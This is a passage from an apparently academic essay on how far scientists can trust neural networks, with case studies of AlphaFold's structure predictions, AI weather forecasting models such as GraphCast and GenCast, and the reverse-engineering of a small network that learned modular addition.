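The simplification brought new errors. A diffusion model produces sharp local detail even where atom positions are uncertain. Many proteins have floppy stretches with no fixed shape, and for these AlphaFold 3 tended to produce compact, plausible structures, an error its makers call hallucination. To reduce it, Abramson and colleagues added predictions from an older AlphaFold to the training data. Those predictions show floppy stretches as long loose loops, which the new network learned to reproduce, so the data made up for some of what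 the new architecture lacked. Predictions could also have the wrong handedness or slightly overlapping atoms, so the team generated several structures with different random seeds and chose among them.

### Physics or memory

A folded protein usually settles into a state of low energy. Some researchers think AlphaFold 2 has learned an approximate energy function, a rule that scores any arrangement of atoms by how stable it would be. Their evidence is that it can rank candidate structures of a protein by quality even without an alignment. Ahdritz and colleagues accept the idea and add that networks trained only briefly do not acquire such a function. The idea also fits the hypothesis that the alignment supplies the rough shape and something else refines it.

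One way to test this is with fold-switching proteins, which have two different stable structures and change from one to the other in response to signals in the cell. AlphaFold 2 has predicted both structures for some of them. It might have learned something about the underlying energies, but *AlphaFold predictions of fold-switched conformations are driven by structure memorization* (2024) offers the simpler explanation that it memorized structures from its training data. A search of the list of structures used to train OpenFold found both forms of every fold switcher in the paper's test. This evidence is indirect, because OpenFold's data run to 2021 and AlphaFold 2's only to April 2018.

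Retraining gives a more direct test. Bryant and Noé trained the AlphaFold 2 architecture on data that left out alternative structures. Their network, CFold, still predicted 57 per cent of the missing alternatives correctly, mostly where the two forms differed by a small or moderate movement. In *AlphaFold2's training set powers its predictions of some fold‐switched conformations*, Schafer and Porter (2025) used CFold to examine eight fold switchers from six families. The review *Fold-switching proteins push the boundaries of conformational ensemble prediction* (2026) describes CFold's failure on fold switchers outside its training set as systematic, and reports that networks with other architectures also perform poorly on them.

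In 2025, researchers tested AlphaFold 3 and similar networks in a different way, by altering the site where a small molecule (a ligand) attaches to a protein. For example, they removed the chemical groups that hold the ligand or filled the pocket with bulky ones. This method resembles the editing of X-rays in the COVID-19 studies. The ligand should no longer bind at the altered site, but the networks often placed it in the same spot. They seem to have relied, at least in part, on the protein's general resemblance to training examples rather than on the forces at the site.

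AlphaFold 2's intermediate structures also do not reliably show how a protein folds. *Current structure predictors are not learning the physics of protein folding* (2022) compared series of such structures with laboratory data on whether proteins fold in one step or through intermediate stages. AlphaFold 2's series matched the data for 61 per cent of the proteins. The length of the protein chain was a better predictor than the methods tested.

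Together these results count against a general energy function that holds for any sequence under any conditions, but they are compatible with a more limited one that works near structures like those in the PDB. Jumper and colleagues describe the network as trained to produce the structure most likely to appear in the PDB. This is usually also the stable structure in nature when a protein has one dominant shape, but for a fold switcher it may only be the form that laboratories have solved more often. The binding-site tests are less direct evidence because they used AlphaFold 3, which has a different architecture and was trained on different data.

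### Does theory in the architecture help a network represent proteins?

Scientists often study a model to draw conclusions about the thing it represents. They can do this with an epidemic model because they agree on what its parts stand for, such as the rate of infection, whereas the parts of a neural network usually have no agreed meaning. Kieval argues in *Deep Neural Networks, Architectural Constraints, and Scientific Representation* (2026) that a standard network applied to a scientific problem without regard to theory therefore gives predictions but does not represent its target in the way scientific models do. He argues that finding interpretable information inside the network afterwards is not enough, because that mainly explains the network.

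Kieval argues that when a network's makers use theory to choose its architecture, their choices restrict what it can learn, or make some solutions easier to learn than others. This gives scientists some reason to believe that the network's internal states track real structure, even if nobody can read those states. He calls this indirect characterization, and AlphaFold 2's triangle updates are one of his examples. He says they require distances to obey the triangle inequality, but they only encourage it. His account can accommodate this correction because it allows architecture to favor some solutions without requiring them, and it treats the support that architecture gives as open to revision.

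OpenFold's results on small training sets support Kieval's view, because an architecture suited to the problem should need fewer examples. But AlphaFold 2 differed from its predecessor in many ways, some unrelated to proteins. AlphaFold 3 is harder for him to explain, because it removed much of the built-in geometry and accuracy rose. If that geometry justifies trust in the network's internal states, removing much of it should have weakened the network. He could reply that the most important part, the processing of pairs, stayed in place. CFold poses another problem for his view, because it has AlphaFold 2's architecture, and therefore the same indirect characterization, yet fails on structures that AlphaFold 2 predicts. Biologists knew the architecture but could not tell from it whether AlphaFold 2's success on those structures came from physics or memorization.

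In *Machine Learning and Theory-Ladenness* (2025), Termine, Ratti and Facchini argue that engineers can build a machine learning model without relying on the theories of the scientific field where it will be used. Many philosophers hold that machine learning in science is inevitably theory-laden, or dependent on such theories, and the three agree only about the use of a model. Gradient descent works the same way on cancer risks and financial risks. Engineers can choose the number and type of layers by the format of the data, and deep networks learn features from the data. Someone who knows nothing about joints could take a network trained to detect Alzheimer's disease in brain images and retrain it to detect arthritis in knees.

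Theory does get into the data, because biologists use biological concepts to collect and label them. Termine and colleagues call this theory-infection and argue that it plays no part in building the model. They also concede that AlphaFold is full of theory. Their example is a network with three stages, for local structure, overall fold and the joining of several chains, which does not match AlphaFold 2's design. The mistake does not undermine their main claim, which is only that accurate models *can* be built without theory.

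AlphaFold 3 gives this claim some support, since a general method replaced several parts designed for proteins. So does SimpleFold, a later network from Apple with a simpler architecture and no alignments. For AlphaFold 2, however, the claim depends on where model-building begins. Using an alignment relies on the theory that related proteins share a shape and that amino acids in contact evolve together. If preparing the alignment counts as handling data, that theory lies outside the model. But its developers chose to give the network an alignment as well as the sequence, and to build blocks that compare the alignment's columns. That choice looks like part of the design, and AlphaFold 2's accuracy depended heavily on it.

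Termine and colleagues measure success by accuracy on test data that resemble the training data. The pneumonia networks also succeeded by that standard, despite their hospital shortcut. Scientists may not need theory to get a high score, but it may help them make a network that works in new conditions, or notice when one does not. Termine and colleagues leave room for this, since they want philosophers to stop asking whether theory is inevitable and ask when scientists ought to use it.

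### Prediction without a mechanism

Experiments have given biologists roughly 300,000 protein structures, and AlphaFold 2 has added more than 200 million predictions. In *The Influence of Artificial Intelligence on Scientific Knowledge*, Boge holds that AlphaFold 2 solved a fifty-year-old prediction problem but left open why and by what mechanism proteins fold as they do. Boge thinks link uncertainty, which is Sullivan's concern, is only part of the difficulty and that what-opacity adds to it.

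According to one argument, discovery can be separated from explanation because a network's parameters lack meaning. To explain a successful prediction, scientists have to give the inputs and outputs a meaning, work out what the trained function represents, and then use other knowledge to connect it with a mechanism. The last step requires suitable concepts. When DeepMind analysed the first AlphaFold, it found that predictions for amino acids in contact depended most on inputs from the helices and sheets they belonged to, which were concepts biologists already had.

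The gap should be widest when scientists are exploring without a firm theory, the network has learned without labels, its finding is unexpected, and understanding that finding would take a radically new concept. AlphaFold 2 meets few of these conditions. It learned from known structures, and it outputs coordinates that biologists can interpret and check in the laboratory. They know what they are trying to explain, even though they lack an account of how the chain reaches its shape.

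Particle physics could provide a more serious case. Physicists already train networks to flag unusual collisions without specifying what to look for. Such a network might find a real excess of strange events that fits no existing theory. Physicists have made discoveries before they could explain them, as with the muon, an unexpected particle similar to the electron but heavier. But they could describe the muon by its mass and charge and begin to theorise about it. In an Actually Smart Hans case, they would first have to work out what the events had in common.

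## Weather forecasts: what the training objective rewards

Meteorologists issue global forecasts several times a day and compare each with the actual weather within days. Few other scientists can test a neural network so often, so forecasting is a good case for studying how far a record of success can justify trust in a network that nobody can fully explain. It also shows how the loss function shapes a network's output, because the effect is visible on a weather map.

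Conventional forecasts come from physical models, which solve equations for the movement of air, heat and moisture on a grid around the Earth. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts runs the leading ones. Its most detailed single forecast is HRES. Its ensemble, ENS, is a set of 50 forecasts that start from slightly different conditions, and their spread indicates how uncertain the outlook is.

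### Stepping the atmosphere forward

GraphCast, a network from Google DeepMind, was one of the first to compete with HRES. Lam, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues (2022) trained it on the years 1979 to 2017 from ERA5, the European Centre's reanalysis, or reconstruction of past weather. To make a reanalysis, the Centre runs a physical model over the past and corrects it with the observations from each 12-hour window. This gives a value for every variable at every grid point, even where nobody took a measurement. GraphCast contains no equations of motion, but a physical model helped to produce every example in its training data. Termine and colleagues would call this theory-infection.

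ERA5 describes the atmosphere at 1,038,240 grid points, about 28 km apart at the equator. Lam and colleagues used five numbers for the surface at each point and six at each of 37 pressure levels, so one state of the weather is about 236 million numbers. GraphCast takes the current state and the one from six hours earlier, and predicts how the weather will change over the next six hours. The computer then feeds the prediction back in as the current state. Forty steps produce a ten-day forecast in less than a minute on a single specialised chip.

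The network's first layer transfers the grid values to a mesh of 40,962 points spread evenly over the globe. Lam and colleagues built the mesh from an icosahedron, a solid with 20 triangular faces, by dividing every triangle into four, six times in succession. They kept the long connections from the coarser meshes so that information can cross an ocean in a few steps. Sixteen layers pass information along the connections, and a final layer returns the result to the grid. The network has 36.7 million parameters. Its architecture reflects the shape of the Earth but encodes much less theory than AlphaFold 2's.

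The loss is the squared difference between the predicted state and ERA5, averaged over N steps:

loss = (1/N) Σₖ ‖x̂ₖ − xₖ‖².

Here x̂ₖ is the prediction after k steps, xₖ is the ERA5 state for that time, and errors at some heights count more than errors at others. Lam and colleagues raised N from 1 to 12 during training. By the end, the network had to keep its errors small over three days while working from its own predictions.

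GraphCast was more accurate than HRES on 90.3 per cent of the 1,380 combinations of variable, height and lead time (how far ahead the forecast reaches) tested. The exceptions were mostly in the stratosphere, where the loss gave errors the least weight.

### Half a storm in each of two places

Suppose that in three days a storm will reach either place A or place B, and that nothing in today's data favours one over the other. The storm brings a wind of 40 m/s, and the other place stays calm. If the network forecasts a wind of f at place A, its expected squared error there is

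½(f − 40)² + ½f².

The slope of this expression is 2f − 40, which is zero at f = 20. The same holds for place B. The best-scoring forecast is therefore 20 m/s in both places, even though we know this will not happen.

A forecast of the full storm at A does worse on average. Half the time it is perfect, but otherwise it is wrong at both places and its squared error is 40² + 40² = 3,200, so the average is 1,600. The blurred forecast always has a squared error of 20² + 20² = 800. In general, the mean of all the possible outcomes gives the lowest average squared error, and the mean of many sharp weather maps is a smooth one.

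Lam and colleagues saw this effect in GraphCast. Training over more steps improved its scores at long lead times but made those forecasts blurrier, because the weather three days ahead is less certain than the weather in six hours. A physical model does not blur like this because its equations give each storm a definite position. To test whether blurring explained GraphCast's lead, the team smoothed the forecasts of both models with the filter that gave each the lowest error. GraphCast still did better on 88 per cent of the combinations. Its advantage was therefore mostly real, but a blurred forecast is little use to someone who needs to know whether a wind of 40 m/s is possible.

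### Scoring a whole range of outcomes

A network can avoid this compromise if training rewards it for producing several different forecasts that together reflect the uncertainty. There are two main ways to do this.

GenCast, another DeepMind network, uses diffusion, the method that AlphaFold 3 uses to place atoms. It makes a forecast by starting from pure noise and cleaning it up in stages, with 39 passes through the network for each 12-hour step. In the two-place example, the network's best guess under heavy noise is still half a storm in each place. But the remaining noise slightly favours one place, and each stage strengthens that bias until the forecast has a full storm there and none in the other. With different starting noise, the storm can end up in the other place.

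In *Can AI-Based Weather Prediction Models Simulate the Butterfly Effect?* (2026), Selz and Craig measured how much detail several networks kept in their wind forecasts. Most networks' winds began to lose energy at scales between 1,000 and 500 km, but GenCast's kept a realistic amount down to about 300 km.

The other approach is to change the score itself. The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) compares an ensemble with the actual outcome y:

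CRPS = E|X − y| − ½E|X − X′|.

X and X′ are forecasts drawn at random from the ensemble, and E stands for the average. The first term penalises forecasts that are far from the outcome. The second rewards spread, so the score does not favour collapsing the ensemble onto the mean. The table applies both scores to the two-place storm, summed over A and B. An ensemble's squared error is calculated from its average forecast.

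| Forecast | Squared error | CRPS |
|---|---|---|
| Full storm at A | 1,600 | 40 |
| No storm | 1,600 | 40 |
| Half a storm at each place | 800 | 40 |
| Ensemble: half the forecasts have the storm at A, half at B | 800 | 20 |
| Ensemble: half the forecasts have storms at both places, half have none | 800 | 20 |

CRPS gives an ensemble a clearly better score than any single forecast. The European Centre trained AIFS-ENS, the ensemble version of its network AIFS, with a loss of this kind. But CRPS is calculated separately for each place, so an ensemble of impossible forecasts, with two storms or none, gets the same score as an ensemble of possible ones (last row of the table).

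DeepMind's newer functional generative networks (FGN) are also trained to minimize CRPS. In *Operational tropical cyclone forecasting with AI*, Alet, Andersson and colleagues (2026) acknowledge that this loss does not necessarily constrain how places and variables vary together. They address this in the architecture by using a short list of random numbers to alter the network's internal calculations. The same random numbers therefore affect the whole map, whereas separate noise at each grid point could change the forecast for one place without changing it for another.

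*Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues, 2026) checked whether this works for tropical cyclones, in which stronger winds go with lower pressure. The rank correlation between the two was −0.83 in FGN's forecasts and −0.84 in GenCast's, compared with −0.88 in the European Centre's analyses. FGN had therefore learned a relationship that its loss never scored directly. The paper notes that this does not show that FGN learned the physical mechanism behind it.

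FGN also combines four networks trained from different random starting weights. An earlier study that Beisbart describes likewise combined 32 networks trained with different seeds. Disagreement between training runs made the black hole results harder to trust, but forecasters can use it to measure uncertainty, and they can check whether the spread is the right size by comparing the forecasts with the actual weather.

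### Physical experiments on a trained network

Good scores don't show whether a network has learned how the atmosphere works or only which weather patterns tend to follow which. Hakim and Masanam (2023) investigated this in *Dynamical Tests of a Deep-Learning Weather Prediction Model*, using Pangu-Weather, a Huawei network trained on ERA5. They gave it situations unlike any in its training data, but for which meteorologists already knew what should happen.

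Each experiment began with the average weather of a season, which is smoother than the weather on any real day. The network would normally change this state, so Hakim and Masanam subtracted that change at every step:

x(t + 1) = N(x(t)) − [N(x̄) − x̄] + f.

N is the network, x̄ is the average state, and f is an optional constant influence such as heating. Without a disturbance, x stays at x̄. The researchers then added a local disturbance and watched it spread. Disturbances take time to spread in the real atmosphere, but nothing in the training required the network to reproduce this delay, so they expected the disturbance to affect the whole globe immediately.

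It did not do so in any of the four experiments. Weak tropical heating of 0.1 °C per day set off a wave pattern that reached the middle latitudes and grew over 20 days, as theory predicts. A low-pressure trough over the western Pacific developed into a storm with fronts, and more storms formed to its west.

In another test, they placed an area of low pressure in the atmosphere without any wind to match it. After one hour, air was flowing towards the low at about 5 m/s. By three hours it had reached 10 m/s and was turning clockwise, as air does in the northern hemisphere because of the Earth's rotation. After six hours it was blowing almost parallel to the contours, close to the balance that meteorologists observe in real weather. A physical model would probably have to be modified before it could run this test.

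In the last experiment, Hakim and Masanam placed weak lows of different strengths over the tropical Atlantic in summer. Those weaker than about 5 hPa did not develop, while stronger ones grew rapidly into hurricanes. When the researchers removed all the water vapour, a storm that had intensified with it died out. Real hurricanes draw their energy from condensing vapour, so the network's forecasts correctly depended on it.

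These experiments reduce link uncertainty in the same way as the edited X-rays in the COVID-19 studies. They are stronger evidence than a forecast score, because a network that merely recalled typical sequences of maps would have had little basis for its predictions. However, the agreement is qualitative. Hakim and Masanam compared the results with published theory and observations and did not run the same experiments in a physical model.

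### Tiny errors that fail to grow

Selz and Craig (2023), in *Can Artificial Intelligence-Based Weather Prediction Models Simulate the Butterfly Effect?*, found that Pangu-Weather did not reproduce the butterfly effect, a basic property of the atmosphere. In physical models, a tiny change in the starting conditions grows extremely fast in thunderstorms and other areas of heavy rain, then spreads to larger scales until, after about two weeks, even the largest weather patterns are unpredictable. In Pangu-Weather, such changes grew only slowly, as if better measurements could extend forecasts without limit.

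Their 2026 study tested six AI models, including GraphCast and GenCast, against a physical model with a 2.5 km grid. Each model made five forecasts from the same day in June 2021, with starting conditions that differed by a thousandth of the usual amount. In the physical model, the variance between the five wind forecasts grew about 100,000-fold in 12 hours, mainly where it rained.

Pangu-Weather and Aurora, a larger network from Microsoft, showed no such growth. GraphCast and GenCast showed some, but the differences were scattered over the map and had little to do with rain. In two other models, the fast growth disappeared when Selz and Craig ran them on an ordinary processor instead of a graphics chip, so they concluded that it came from numerical noise.

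After about two days, errors grew at a similar rate in all the models, doubling roughly once a day. This explains why the problem had not shown up in forecast scores. Selz and Craig cite an estimate that the butterfly effect would dominate only if starting errors were about a tenth of their present size. GenCast may have a related weakness with errors of ordinary size. *Butterfly Effect and the Kinetic Energy Cascade* (2026) cites an analysis suggesting that GenCast underestimates how fast uncertainty grows at the largest and smallest scales.

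Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues (2026) argue in *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past* that the missing butterfly effect comes mainly from the training data, rather than from squared-error loss, even though that loss smooths away small features. They trained 12 networks on a standard toy atmosphere with 8 slow variables and 256 fast ones, varying the data but keeping the architecture and loss the same. Networks trained on only the slow variables, at long intervals, forecast them well and showed no butterfly effect. Networks trained on all the variables at the shortest interval showed explosive error growth, and their forecasts of the slow variables were about seven times worse.

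They found a similar trade-off in Pangu-Weather, which consists of four separate networks for steps of 1, 3, 6 and 24 hours. The 24-hour network made useful forecasts up to 9.3 days ahead. Tiny errors grew quickly in the 1-hour network, but when run on its own it made useful forecasts only 2.0 days ahead. A nine-day forecast takes 9 steps with the 24-hour network and 216 with the 1-hour network, so accumulated mistakes probably explain part of the lost accuracy. They are unlikely to explain all of the change in error growth, because in the toy atmosphere, networks given only the slow variables mostly kept their slow error growth even at the shortest interval.

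Hassanzadeh and colleagues also trained networks to predict the weather backwards in time. A physical model cannot do this, because friction and mixing destroy information about the past, and small errors grow rapidly when the equations run in reverse. But their ERA5 network had learned a smoother and more reversible system than the real atmosphere, and it predicted the past with some skill for 6.5 days, compared with 9.1 days for the future.

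Their explanation is that the networks learn the average effect of small, fast processes on large weather systems without the rapid errors those processes cause. Training rewards the networks for accurately predicting large-scale weather some hours ahead, and not reproducing the butterfly effect helps them do that.

### Storms stronger than any in the training data

Meteorologists use the term gray swan for an extreme event that is physically possible but absent from the historical record. In a 2025 paper in *PNAS*, Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues studied how a network handles such events by removing strong storms from its training data. They trained one version of FourCastNet, a network developed with Nvidia, on all of the ERA5 data, and another on the same data without tropical cyclones of categories 3 to 5, the strongest on the five-point hurricane scale. For other versions, they removed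 these cyclones from only one ocean basin, either the North Atlantic or the western Pacific. They then tested every version on category 5 storms from later years.

The versions were about equally accurate on global weather. But the version trained without strong cyclones could not forecast category 5 storms accurately, so it had not learned to extrapolate from weak cyclones to strong ones. Versions trained without strong storms from only one basin could still forecast them there with some skill, apparently because they had learned from similar storms elsewhere. Since only the training data differed, this is good evidence that the missing storms caused the failure. Such a failure may not appear at all in an ordinary global score.

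GraphCast did well at predicting Dubai's unprecedented rainfall in 2024, a real case that supports the more encouraging half of this result. *Predicting regional gray swans via translocation* (Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues, 2026) studies the case as an example of a network transferring what it has learned from one region to another.

Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026), in *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, studied events that were new to the networks without any data having been removed from their training set. For each grid point and calendar month, they found the highest and lowest temperature and the strongest wind in ERA5 from 1979 to 2017. They then collected every case in 2020 that broke one of these records, which gave 162,751 heat records, 32,991 cold records and 53,345 wind records.

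Across all the data, GraphCast and a Chinese network, Fuxi, forecast temperature better than HRES at most lead times. For record-breaking temperatures, HRES beat them and Pangu-Weather at nearly all lead times. The networks' forecasts were too cool for heat records and too warm for cold records, and their errors grew almost in proportion to the margin by which an event broke the record. Zhang and colleagues compare this to a soft cap near the most extreme value in the training data.

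Choosing cases by what happened can favour a model that predicts extremes too often. The team therefore also chose cases by what each model had forecast, and HRES still performed best. The results for 2018 were similar. However, the number of records overstates the independent evidence, because one heatwave can break records at thousands of neighbouring grid points.

All these networks gave single forecasts, so blurring could explain some of their error. But HRES had its largest advantage at short lead times, when the weather is least uncertain and blurring should matter least. That favours poor extrapolation as the explanation. Zhang and colleagues did not test ensemble networks, but expect them to have the same difficulty because they learn from the same history.

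The cyclone study by Chalumeau and colleagues partly fills this gap, although most of its 178 storms had precedents. For storms in 2025, FGN gave the observed positions a higher probability than ENS did in about 90 per cent of the 41 cases compared, and GenCast did so in 78 per cent. Both FGN and GenCast underestimated the strongest winds.

The loss does not explain this second result, since both networks learned to reproduce a range of outcomes. Cyclones are too weak in ERA5, because its grid cannot resolve their centres, and the loss rewards a network for matching the distribution in its training data even where that distribution is wrong. Further training on sharper analyses did not remove the bias.

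### Hurricane forecasts in real time

DeepMind's hurricane model, WeatherNext Cyclones, corrects this problem by changing what training rewards. Alet and colleagues trained it simultaneously on the usual global analyses and a database of nearly 5,000 observed cyclones. The database takes up about 10 megabytes, compared with 20 terabytes for the analyses. For each cyclone, the network had to predict the location of the centre, the maximum wind and the extent of strong winds, along with the rest of the weather. It could therefore learn that certain coarse patterns on the grid go with much stronger winds than the grid contains.

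Tests on storms from 2023 and 2024 gave these average errors for the predicted position five days ahead.

| Model | Error at five days |
|---|---|
| WeatherNext Cyclones | 230 km |
| GenCast | 335 km |
| ENS | 370 km |

In three-day forecasts, the network's error for maximum wind was 3.75 knots smaller than that of HAFS, a detailed regional model that the US government built for hurricanes. Meteorologists had thought that forecasting a hurricane's strength required such detail. Physical models remain useful, however. Adding the network to the average of models that US forecasters use reduced position errors by 28 per cent and also improved forecasts of strength.

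Alet and colleagues consider the result a challenge to the view that machine learning does poorly on extremes. The result does challenge that view for cyclones as strong as those in the database. But the database includes many very strong storms, so this test doesn't show whether the network could forecast a storm stronger than any of them.

The US National Hurricane Center began using the model in its official forecasts in 2025. Lowry (2026), in *The AI Model that Continues to Blow Away the Competition*, reported on the 2026 season up to 6 September, using figures from a former branch chief at the Center. Over the Atlantic and the eastern and central Pacific, the model's position errors were smaller than those of the Center's official forecasts, by up to 30 per cent at five days. Its forecasts of storm strength were only about as accurate as the official ones, and a method that combines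 several models and corrects their biases forecast strength best.

Official forecasters also try to avoid sudden changes, because evacuations depend on their advice. DeepMind's forecasts for Hurricane Lowell, which passed close to Hawaii in September, were the most accurate overall but at first changed much more from one update to the next than the official ones did.

Hurricane Isaias hit the Florida Panhandle in early October. Conventional models had initially predicted it would move towards southeastern Louisiana, while DeepMind's had predicted the right area from the start (Meszaros, 2026, *How AI is transforming hurricane forecasts*).

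The European Centre has run AIFS alongside its physical model since February 2025, and the ensemble version, AIFS-ENS, since July 2025. Lowry reports that the Centre's AI forecasts predicted the paths of hurricanes well in 2025 but predicted their strength less accurately than a simple estimate from past averages. In August 2026 the Centre introduced a correction to the network's output that cut the error in strength to a third of its earlier size in tests on the 2025 season. As of September 2026, the correction covered the single forecast but not the ensemble.

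### What daily verification can establish

Computational reliabilism requires a record of past success, and weather networks have a much better one than the black hole networks, whose record came only from simulated cases. In live forecasting, information from the test cannot leak into training, because the weather being forecast has not happened yet, and a shortcut that works only on archived data will soon fail. Success in live forecasts is therefore strong evidence that a network is reliable for ordinary weather a few days ahead, and no one has to interpret the network's weights to obtain it.

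Verification provides weaker evidence for rare events. Tropical cyclones cover only about 0.5 per cent of grid points in global climate simulations, so they hardly affect a global average. Researchers have to check cyclone forecasts separately, as in the hurricane comparisons, and even then a season provides only a few dozen storms. They can't check forecasts of a storm stronger than any on record until one occurs.

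A network's score also depends on the data used to judge it. Lam and colleagues scored GraphCast against ERA5, the same reanalysis it was trained on. A network can score well on such a test by reproducing the reanalysis's errors, including winds that are too weak. Comparing forecasts with observed cyclone records revealed this wind bias because those records came from outside the reanalysis. The networks also start each forecast from an analysis that a physical model helped to produce, so their success is partly due to the system that produced that analysis.

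Some forecasts cannot be checked against real weather. *Gray Swan Factory* (Hakim and Agrawal, 2026) used gradient descent to find small changes to the starting conditions of Hurricane Fiona, a 2022 storm that moved north over the Atlantic. In the resulting forecast, the storm turned west like Hurricane Sandy in 2012, with a central pressure more than 20 hPa lower than Sandy's. Planners could use such storms to prepare for disasters that have not yet happened. But if the forecast comes from a trained network, the network's accuracy on daily forecasts is little help in judging whether such a storm is possible, and a physical model would have to confirm that it is.

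Climate change raises the same problem more gradually. Lam and colleagues trained versions of GraphCast on data ending in 2017, 2018, 2019 and 2020, and tested them on 2021. The version trained on data through 2020 did better than the one trained on data through 2017, which they suggest may be because it captured recent trends. Forecasters can retrain a network every year, and daily verification will show if its forecasts become less accurate. But warming also makes record-breaking heat more frequent, and Zhang and colleagues found the largest errors in those cases.

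Forecasters making projections decades ahead cannot wait for the outcome and then retrain. Researchers are already training similar networks to imitate climate models, usually on data averaged over large areas and long time steps. Hassanzadeh and colleagues warn that this averaging may remove physics that matters little for next week's weather but a great deal for the climate. They cite simplified experiments in which networks trained without some of a system's variables failed to reproduce how the system responded to an outside influence.

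Physical models partly share this problem, because modellers adjust their approximations for clouds and other small processes to fit the present climate. But the laws of motion and energy in these models will still hold in a warmer world, whereas scientists do not know which of a network's learned relationships will still hold.

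## A network that learned modular addition: what training produced

Meteorologists know the laws of the atmosphere but can't tell how closely a trained network follows them. Modular addition is far simpler. It works like arithmetic on a clock, where 8 + 6 makes 2, and a + b mod p is the remainder after dividing a + b by p. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a small network to add modulo 113 and then worked out how it does so. The data, architecture and training code are simple and fully known, so anything opaque about the network must come from what training did to its parameters.

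### A late jump in accuracy

The complete addition table for p = 113 has 12,769 entries. Nanda and colleagues trained the network on 30 per cent of them, about 3,800, and tested it on the rest. Each number enters the network as a list of 113 entries, with a 1 in one position and 0 everywhere else, so the input does not show that 7 comes after 6. A first set of weights, the embedding, turns each number into 128 learned values. These pass through a single transformer layer, the type of layer that language models stack many times. It has four attention heads, which combine information about a and b, and 512 ordinary units. The output is a score for each of the 113 possible answers. The network has about 227,000 parameters, 17 times as many as the aftershock network.

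Every training step used all the training pairs at once, so the order of the examples had no effect on the result, unlike in the one-parameter model. Training also included weight decay, a form of regularisation that shrinks the weights slightly at every step.

The network soon got every training pair right, but its accuracy on the other pairs stayed low. A modeller watching a validation set would have diagnosed overfitting and stopped training. Nanda and colleagues continued, and after about 10,000 passes through the training data, accuracy on the unseen pairs rose to nearly 100 per cent. This kind of delayed jump, which researchers first reported in 2022, is known as grokking.

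### Addition as rotation

Nanda and colleagues then reverse-engineered the network, working back from its weights to the procedure behind its answers. They found that the embedding places the numbers on circles. Each circle has a whole-number frequency k, and the number a sits at the angle 2πka/p. With k = 1, the numbers from 0 to p − 1 go round the circle once, like the hours on a clock, and with k = 2 they go round twice. If w = 2πk/p, the point for a has the coordinates cos(wa) and sin(wa). Adding two numbers then amounts to adding their angles, and a full turn leads back to the same point, just as adding p to a number does not change its remainder after division by p.

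To add the angles, the network combines the coordinates of a and b according to two identities from school trigonometry:

cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb)

sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa) cos(wb) + cos(wa) sin(wb)

The output weights then compare the result with every possible answer c, using a third identity:

cos(w(a + b − c)) = cos(w(a + b)) cos(wc) + sin(w(a + b)) sin(wc)

A cosine reaches its maximum of 1 when its angle is zero or a whole number of turns. When p is prime, this happens only if a + b − c is a multiple of p, so the right answer gets the highest score.

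If p = 5, k = 1, a = 3 and b = 4, each step round the circle is 72°, so 3 lies at 216° and 4 at 288°. Their coordinates are (−0.81, −0.59) and (0.31, −0.95). The first two identities combine these into (−0.81, 0.59), the point at 144°, where the number 2 lies. The third identity gives the scores.

| Possible answer c | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Angle for a + b − c | 144° | 72° | 0° | −72° | −144° |
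| Score | −0.81 | 0.31 | 1 | 0.31 | −0.81 |

With p = 113, a single frequency barely separates the right answer from the closest wrong ones. At k = 1, the right answer scores 1 and the answers next to it score 0.998. At k = 14, the answers 8 away score 0.998, because 14 × 8 = 112 steps, one short of a full turn. But at k = 35 those same answers score −0.99, so their total over the two frequencies is close to 0, while the right answer's is 2. The network that Nanda and colleagues studied added up the scores from five frequencies (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52). If all five count equally, the right answer gets 5 and the highest-scoring wrong answer gets 2.6.

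### Removing everything else

The first evidence for this method was the regularity of the weights. Only six of the 56 possible frequencies appeared noticeably in the embedding, and the later parts of the network used only five of those. Of the 512 units, 433 closely followed a single frequency. The output weights responded almost entirely to ten combinations of the units, a cosine and a sine for each of the five frequencies.

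Such patterns could still be a by-product of some other method, so Nanda and colleagues also changed the trained network and measured its loss.

| Change | Loss |
|---|---|
| None | 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Replace the 433 units with the waves fitted to them | 2.5 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Remove all other frequencies from the scores | 0.7 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Keep only the ten combinations | 1.2 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Remove the ten combinations | 5.27 |

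Without the ten combinations, the network did worse than guessing, since giving all 113 answers the same probability would produce a loss of 4.73. Removing any one of the five frequencies also raised the loss considerably, while removing what the proposed method does not use made the network slightly better. These results are stronger evidence than a saliency map offers, because they show that the five frequencies are both necessary and sufficient.

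### What happened before the jump

Once Nanda and colleagues knew the final method, they could look for it earlier in training. At each stage they calculated the loss with only the five frequencies kept in the scores, and the loss on the training pairs with those frequencies removed.

| Phase | Passes through the data | Loss with only the five frequencies | Training loss without them |
|---|---|---|---|
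| Memorisation | 0 to 1,400 | Stays high | Falls |
| Circuit formation | 1,400 to 9,400 | Starts to fall | Rises |
| Cleanup | 9,400 to 14,000 | Keeps falling | Levels off |

In the first phase, the network fitted the training pairs without using the frequencies it would later use. In the second, it gradually came to rely on those frequencies, but its accuracy on unseen pairs barely changed. That accuracy jumped only in the third phase, when the memorised answers faded and stopped interfering.

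Weight decay probably drove the change, because the trigonometric method fits the training pairs with smaller weights than memorisation needs. Grokking did not occur without weight decay or some other regularisation. With enough training pairs, the training and test losses fell together, with no delay. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) presents the case as an example of explaining how a network learned its method as well as how the method works. However, the two measurements require knowing the final frequencies, and Nanda and colleagues could not predict when a jump would come.

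He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, give a slightly different account, based on a simpler network without attention. In that network, the frequencies already grow during memorisation, but each unit contains a mixture of them, which weight decay later prunes. They also found that the network first learned the training pairs whose mirror image was also in the training set, such as (3, 4) and (4, 3). Its accuracy on the remaining training pairs fell to zero before it learned them.

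### Clocks and pizzas

Soon after the first analysis, *The Clock and the Pizza* (Zhong, Liu and colleagues, 2023) reported that very similar networks often used another method. The paper called the method of adding angles the clock and the new one, in which the network takes the midpoint between the points for a and b, the pizza.

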